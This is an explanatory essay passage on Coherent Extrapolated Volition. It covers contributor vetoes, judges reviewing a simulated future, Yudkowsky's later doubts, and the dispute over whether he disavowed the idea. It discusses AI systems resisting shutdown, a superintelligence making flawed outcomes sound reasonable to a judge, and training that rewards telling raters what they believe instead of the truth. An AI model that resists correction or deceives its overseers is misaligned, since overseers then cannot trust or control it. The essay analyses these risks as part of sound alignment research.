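### What gives contributors a veto?

Arbital answers that nobody may use the contributors' own power against them. If they would regret having built the AI, they have no duty of fairness to run it. This is much like the 2004 argument that programmers may always refuse to take part, and it makes a good case for letting them shut the AI down.

The case for the fallback is weaker. If the contributors reject everyone's CEV, the AI produces a different outcome that leaves out some people's wishes, instead of stopping. Their votes can therefore lead to the full CEV, the fallback or a shutdown. Choosing among three outcomes gives them at most 1.6 bits of influence, the same amount Yudkowsky allowed the programmers when he let them try three definitions. This influence is small, but greater than an off switch allows.

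Someone also has to decide who counts as a contributor. Arbital would weight people by some mixture of how much they accomplished, how much they could reasonably have expected to accomplish, and how much they did compared with what they could have done. A clerk who gave the project all her savings would count for more than a billionaire who gave 1% of his fortune by the last measure, but probably for far less by the first. Rich Carol, who wanted extra weight in CEV itself, would get extra weight in the veto instead.

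Arbital's example of people who could stop the outcome also includes someone who merely decided not to oppose the project. If allowing the project counts as contributing, a government that could have banned it might deserve a large vote, and so might the voters who elected that government. A broader definition of contributor makes the group more like humanity as a whole and less likely to reject what humanity wants.

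The contributors might also be the selfish ones. If extrapolated humanity were kind, they could reject both its CEV and the fallback, but they couldn't use the vote to enslave everyone else. But after the shutdown, the living contributors would still have the AI and could write a new definition of volition, so the check protects humanity from them only if something else limits their attempts.

### Looking without being tempted

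People who check the result are tempted to override it. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who look at the result of their CEV and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. If they avoid this temptation by not looking, an unforeseen flaw might turn their world into paperclips. Looking would also help them find mistakes and train the system better, but the more they learn about the outcome, the more easily they can change it to suit themselves.

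Arbital suggests letting one volunteer look at the outcome, possibly in a room with explosives that go off if the volunteer rejects it. After a rejection, the programmers wouldn't know what the volunteer saw. This prevents them from adjusting the definition to get a particular future, but also from finding out what went wrong.

The explosives give the judge a powerful reason to say "yes". A judge who thinks the outcome is probably bad may still approve it, because saying "no" means death and the outcome might turn out to be good. The programmers could look for a volunteer who doesn't fear death, but such a person may have unusual views about what makes a future good. They could instead isolate the judge for life after a "no", which would weaken the incentive to accept but leave a witness who might reveal what they saw.

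Even an honest judge may not understand the outcome. Looking at each of eight billion predicted lives for one second would take more than 250 years, so the judge would have to rely on a summary, and an AI that had misunderstood what people value might leave out something important. Random samples would help the judge find common problems. If 1% of people would lead terrible lives, a judge who looked at 300 random lives would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. But if the problem affected only one person in a million, or 8,000 people in total, the chance would be about 0.03%.

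The judge could also see everything and still misunderstand it. A crowd of smiling people might be happy, or the AI might have altered them so that they can't stop smiling. The judge could ask the AI for an explanation, but a superintelligence can probably make almost anything sound reasonable.

Arbital warns that looking at the simulated future might itself be dangerous, because it could contain things that directly hack the mind of anyone who looks at them. They might be there by accident, for example in entertainment that people had spent centuries making more gripping. The AI could remove them first, but then the judge would have to trust the AI to decide what is safe to see, and possibly which parts of the future to hide.

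### Why a judge doesn't settle the target

Cederborg argues that even a good check doesn't make it less urgent to work out what goal an AI should have. The off switch might fail. Reckless people sure they have found the right goal might remove it. Sensible people might disable it too. If a judge kept rejecting the AI while a rival was about to launch something worse, they might reasonably conclude that the judge was faulty and launch without one. If the judge were as easily shocked as the strict one above, most rejections would be mistakes, which would make that conclusion more tempting.

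Cederborg also worries that a judge could create a false sense of security, just as a driver who thinks a seatbelt prevents all injuries might be safer without it. Even a judge that works can make things worse. If it catches every technical failure, the programmers may eventually succeed in building an AI that does exactly what a terrible goal requires. He doesn't oppose having a judge, and thinks a careful team might well be better off with one.

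His main example uses an *extrapolated* judge, while the judge in the 2004 essay is a living person. Suppose the programmers mean to extrapolate a man named Steve, but misunderstand what a human mind is. Their procedure picks out something that isn't Steve, though it is defined by the details of his neurons, and makes it highly intelligent. This mind knows about the mistake, but because it didn't come from a human, it feels deeply uncomfortable about interfering with anything humans have started. It therefore approves the launch of an AI that will hurt Steve. The real Steve doesn't understand the problem, so he doesn't object, and neither does the AI, because its goal depends on the same definitions.

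The programmers might try to prevent this by requiring that an extrapolated judge approve of the procedure that produced it. Cederborg points out that this requirement favors minds that don't see what is wrong with the procedure. If CEV depends on the same mistaken assumption, the requirement could screen out the judges who would have rejected it.

The three-stage check has a serious weakness because the AI extrapolates the contributors too, so one mistake could affect both the result and their vote on it. Suppose the main extrapolation has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and the contributors' vote independently has a 10% chance of missing it. A flawed result then gets through 1% of the time. If the same mistaken idea about extrapolation causes both failures, a flawed result gets through up to 10% of the time, as if there were no vote. A living judge doesn't depend on the extrapolation in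 this way, but needs the AI's help to understand its predictions.

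## What Yudkowsky later doubted and what he kept

Yudkowsky has expressed doubts about CEV since the essay that introduced it. He changed his mind about some details of the design within days, and he gradually gave up on anyone building CEV as their first superintelligence. These doubts are separate from whether CEV is the right goal for a superintelligence. People often report that he gave up on CEV, but in about 2016 he still called it the ideal, and he didn't take that back in the later remarks that people cite against it.

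### The doubts of 2004

At the start of the essay, Yudkowsky described it as current in May 2004 and joked that it would stay current until late June, when he had scheduled an unexpected insight. He then added that the insight had taken only two days, but that the text still wasn't "too far from the mark".

Yudkowsky realized that he had confused a first program with a lasting order of the world, but this left most of the proposal unchanged. Even so, he announced "This essay is already obsolete!" and complained that nothing he had tried to write in the past three years still matched his thinking by the time he published it.

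His remark that he might scrap CEV in 2005 goes further, because it covers the whole idea. He made it to stress that he was still working on the problems, and he didn't say what would lead him to scrap it. One possible reason, which he mentions elsewhere in the essay, is that some of those problems might prove impossible or ill-defined. An ill-defined problem would be worse than a difficult one, because better engineering can't discover what Fred would want after another fifty years of growing up if there is no fact about it.

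Yudkowsky also had "Applied Theology" as a fallback in case extrapolating volition didn't work. This apparently meant building a humane god and letting it run things. He preferred CEV because it wouldn't hand humanity's destiny to an outside power, but he thought the god would be better than extinction. He hadn't found a goal he liked better than CEV, and he kept it, describing it again in *What I Think, If Not Why* and on Arbital.

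In 2004, Yudkowsky also compared arguing about an AI's goal to planning a revolution's victory party before anyone is in a position to fight. He thought it more urgent to find out how to build a superintelligence that doesn't kill everyone. As he became more pessimistic about that, CEV mattered less to his plans, whatever he thought of it as a goal.

### Why CEV should not be the first AI

In 2004, CEV was the goal for the first superintelligence, which the institute hoped to finish before anyone else built a dangerous one. By the time he restated CEV on Arbital, Yudkowsky wanted at least two AIs. He described CEV as the "literally optimal or ideal or normative" use of an autonomous superintelligence, if its builders trust themselves to align it perfectly with a very complicated goal. He thought CEV was much too hard for a first attempt, and gave three reasons.

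CEV gives the AI an open-ended mission. A Task AGI asked for a vaccine can stop once it has made one, and people can look at what it did before giving it another job. An AI carrying out CEV has no such stopping point and acts without waiting for instructions, so a small flaw in its goal has much longer to do harm.

The goal also refers to itself. Under CEV, the AI has to find out what people would want it to do, which of their desires they would want it to use in finding that out, and what they would want in its place. By contrast, what counts as a vaccine doesn't depend on what the AI concludes about the request.

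Finally, terms in the goal, such as "know more", need interpreting, so the builders would first have to teach an AI to understand what people mean by their instructions.

Yudkowsky allowed for an exception if CEV turned out to be formally simpler than it looked and general AI was far enough off to leave plenty of time for safety work. If general AI was 20 years away or less, he thought it wiser to build a Task AGI and have it perform a "pivotal act", something big enough to stop anyone else from destroying the world with AI. His usual example is burning every GPU, the type of chip that trains most AI systems. In his June 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he says he doesn't recommend doing this and chose the example as a slight overestimate of how powerful the act would have to be.

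This plan uses CEV to settle beforehand what people will do once the immediate danger is over. According to Arbital, everyone in a project might accept CEV as the goal of their second AI. They could also set up checks now to make sure that whoever is in charge later is still working toward CEV.

The plan gives people time to study a working AI before they attempt anything as difficult as CEV, but it also makes the programmers harder to restrain. In the 2004 design, they give up control when they launch the AI. In the later plan, they control the first AI, which can destroy the world's computer chips, until they launch the second. If they decide to keep the first AI, there may be nobody strong enough to make them build the second. Waiting lets them learn more, but it also gives them more chances to use the first AI for something else. Launching CEV immediately would avoid that temptation,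 but the outcome would depend entirely on a definition of volition that nobody had tested on a powerful AI.

### An AI that needs no correction and one that accepts it

In item 24 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky contrasts two approaches to alignment. One is a "CEV-style Sovereign", an AI that wants exactly what people's extrapolated selves want. People could safely let it run the future even though it wouldn't accept attempts to stop it. The other is a *corrigible* AI, which doesn't want exactly what people want but lets them correct it or switch it off.

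He warned that people who confuse these approaches can mislead themselves about how hard alignment is. Suppose someone asks a designer what happens if the AI has the wrong values, and the designer answers that people can switch it off. Asked why the AI would let them, the designer answers that it wants what they want. Each answer assumes that the designer has solved one of the two problems, so a designer who relies on both may not notice that he has solved neither.

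Yudkowsky thought both approaches looked unworkable, and CEV more so. He had grown steadily more pessimistic about getting CEV into a machine. In 2004 he thought that ordinary programming was hopeless but that people could teach the procedure to an AI that was already intelligent. On Arbital he still relied on teaching, but said people probably wouldn't get it right the first time. In *AGI Ruin* he wrote that CEV was "unteachable on-the-first-try", because the data, the learning method and the thing to be learned were all far out of reach.

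Values are harder to teach than facts partly because an AI's observations can show that a belief is false but not that a goal is wrong. An AI that is mistaken about where the diamond is will eventually open an empty box, but one with a slightly wrong definition of what Fred wants can pass every test without encountering anything that contradicts that definition.

Towards_Keeperhood (2026) gives a more detailed example in *Advanced Intro to AI Alignment 2: What Values May an AI Learn?*, a LessWrong post of 2 January 2026. The post describes a hypothetical chatbot with two important parts, a model that predicts how the user will respond and a critic that learns from human ratings which replies to prefer. The trainers would like the critic to prefer honest replies, which match what the chatbot believes. But the raters sometimes reward a falsehood because they believe it. A critic that prefers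 replies matching the *rater's* beliefs will therefore predict the ratings better than one that prefers honest replies, and it is about as easy to learn, so training will favor it.

The same thing can happen with helpfulness. Towards_Keeperhood takes "what the human wants" to mean what the person would like if they knew all the consequences of the AI's actions, which is a simple form of extrapolated volition. Whether the person will like the reply is a simpler idea and predicts the rating better, so the critic learns that instead. The example shows how a training method could reward an AI for learning what people approve of instead of what they would want. It doesn't show that current language models have learned the wrong goal, because they don't have a separate critic of this kind and they start by learning from human writing, which probably helps explain why they are mostly nice.

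Corrigibility has a different problem, which is that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off. As Yudkowsky puts it in *AGI Ruin*, "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". MIRI's researchers tried to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to make them do it, and they failed. Yudkowsky compares training an AI to be corrigible to getting a system that has learned arithmetic to answer 555 when asked for 222 + 222. The system may give that answer in training, but the exception will probably break down on new problems that look very different from the training problems.

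This is also a problem for the plan on Arbital, because a Task AGI has to accept correction. If Yudkowsky is right, building one first improves people's chances, but the chances still aren't good.

He didn't think any of this was impossible in principle. He guessed that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. The difficulty is that people don't get to try again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of working, twenty attempts have about an 88% chance of at least one success. But if the first failure kills everyone, the chance stays at 10%.

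### Strawberries and luxury targets

Yudkowsky uses a task easier than CEV to test whether people can control a very powerful AI without first teaching it most of what they value. The AI has to put two strawberries on a plate that are identical down to their cells, though not down to their molecules. Nobody knows how to do this, so the AI would probably have to invent new technology, and an AI that can do that is dangerous. It passes if it produces the strawberries without causing a disaster. It can pass without working out whether freedom matters more than happiness, or what one person will think of another in fifty years.

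In a remark that a commenter quoted under *Advanced Intro to AI Alignment 2*, Yudkowsky said CEV was "much much more difficult" than the strawberry task, and that he had written it off for "a baby's first try at constructing superintelligence". He expected that first try to fail at the strawberry task too, and everyone to die. Even if a miracle made the strawberry task succeed, he wrote, it wouldn't be enough to get CEV right on the first try, so there was no room for "luxury targets like CEV".

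The harsh remark concerns what beginners can build. Calling coherent extrapolated volition a luxury implies that it is desirable but too difficult for them, and Yudkowsky didn't suggest that a perfectly aligned superintelligence should do anything else.

He went further on Arbital in 2023, in the note where he accepted Cederborg's objection to a random dictator. He wrote that CEV probably wasn't a good thing for "baseline humans" to attempt, even if they had a long time to think about it. By this standard, a project that had survived its pivotal act and spent decades preparing shouldn't attempt CEV even with its second AI, because its members would still be baseline humans. Presumably someone smarter would have to do it, perhaps people who had found a way to improve their own minds.

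Here he retreated further from his 2004 position than in anything he wrote about strawberries, since he had once expected to help write the first program himself. But his doubts were again about the builders, and he did not change the page's description of CEV as the ideal.

### The claim that he disavowed CEV

In the comments on *Advanced Intro to AI Alignment 2*, one reader, citing LessWrong's wiki, wrote that anyone who mentions CEV should add that its creator "almost immediately disavowed it". Another reader replied that Yudkowsky had definitely not disavowed it, and guessed that the claim came from misreading his advice not to attempt CEV first.

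According to the source, a different wiki entry with almost the same name, Yudkowsky "considered CEV obsolete almost immediately after its publication in 2004", and his essay had conflated CEV as an initial dynamic with CEV as a Nice Place to Live.

The entry was right about the conflation. Just after explaining the difference between two purposes, Yudkowsky wrote in the essay that he had been "conflating the two purposes". But the entry was wrong to say that he called CEV obsolete. He said that about the essay, which went out of date while he kept CEV and revised it. His remark about scrapping CEV in 2005 would be stronger evidence that he had turned against it, but he mentioned that only as a possibility.

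After seeing the correct entry again, the first reader conceded that "disavowed" was "probably the wrong term". The reader still thought CEV had a fundamental flaw, because people's answers would depend on which direction the AI extrapolated them in and how it idealized them. This objection is serious, and it doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's opinion of CEV. The reader also preferred the term "human values", because it makes it more obvious how much people still have to work out.

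By late November 2026, LessWrong's entry no longer contained the sentence about CEV being obsolete. Another misleading passage remains. It lists difficulty of implementation as one of CEV's main problems and quotes Yudkowsky's phrase "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless". He did think CEV was difficult, but in the essay that phrase describes writing it as an ordinary computer program, which he never planned to do.

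### How people use CEV now

Yudkowsky's best-known recent work is about whether anyone should build a superintelligence. In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares warn against building one, and they have also published a draft treaty online. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky had argued that if the powerful developers all held back, they would only delay the danger, unless progress in computer hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. A treaty that achieved this would buy time, which is the role Arbital gives to the Task AGI. It wouldn't settle what goal to choose if people later decided to build a superintelligence.

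The reader who defended CEV in a comment on *Advanced Intro to AI Alignment 2* values it mostly as a shared idea of what a good outcome would look like and how people could eventually divide the gains from AI fairly. CEV can serve this purpose even if nobody can build it. But people who agree on the name may have different procedures in mind, and they might stop agreeing once someone has to decide how far to extrapolate.

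Towards_Keeperhood agrees that nobody should aim for CEV at present, but thinks people may need something like it in the long run. An AI that follows instructions might be enough for now, but it is unclear whether it would still be helpful if its intelligence kept increasing without limit.

The reader who withdrew the word "disavowed" contrasts CEV with two other ideas. One is a "long reflection", a period in which humanity is safe from immediate danger and takes its time to decide what to do with the future. This leaves humans with more power than CEV does, because living people reach the conclusions themselves instead of having an AI predict them. But people who reflect for a long time can grow apart, or fall under the influence of whoever controls the discussion. People could combine the two by using a long reflection to decide whether to run CEV.

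The other idea is an AI that follows instructions. The reader expects developers to aim for this because it is easier to build and sell. Working out what one person means by an order is easier than working out what they would want across all possible futures, and much easier than doing so for everyone. But someone still has to give the orders, and if the AI is a superintelligence, its obedience could give its owner the power over everyone else that Yudkowsky designed CEV to withhold from Dennis.

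Some recent papers criticize CEV as an ideal. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) contrasts it with fixed standards that no wish could override, and Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) treats it as one of several goals that leave individuals unprotected. Both papers object to what CEV would do if it worked, so Yudkowsky's pessimism about building it doesn't answer their objections.
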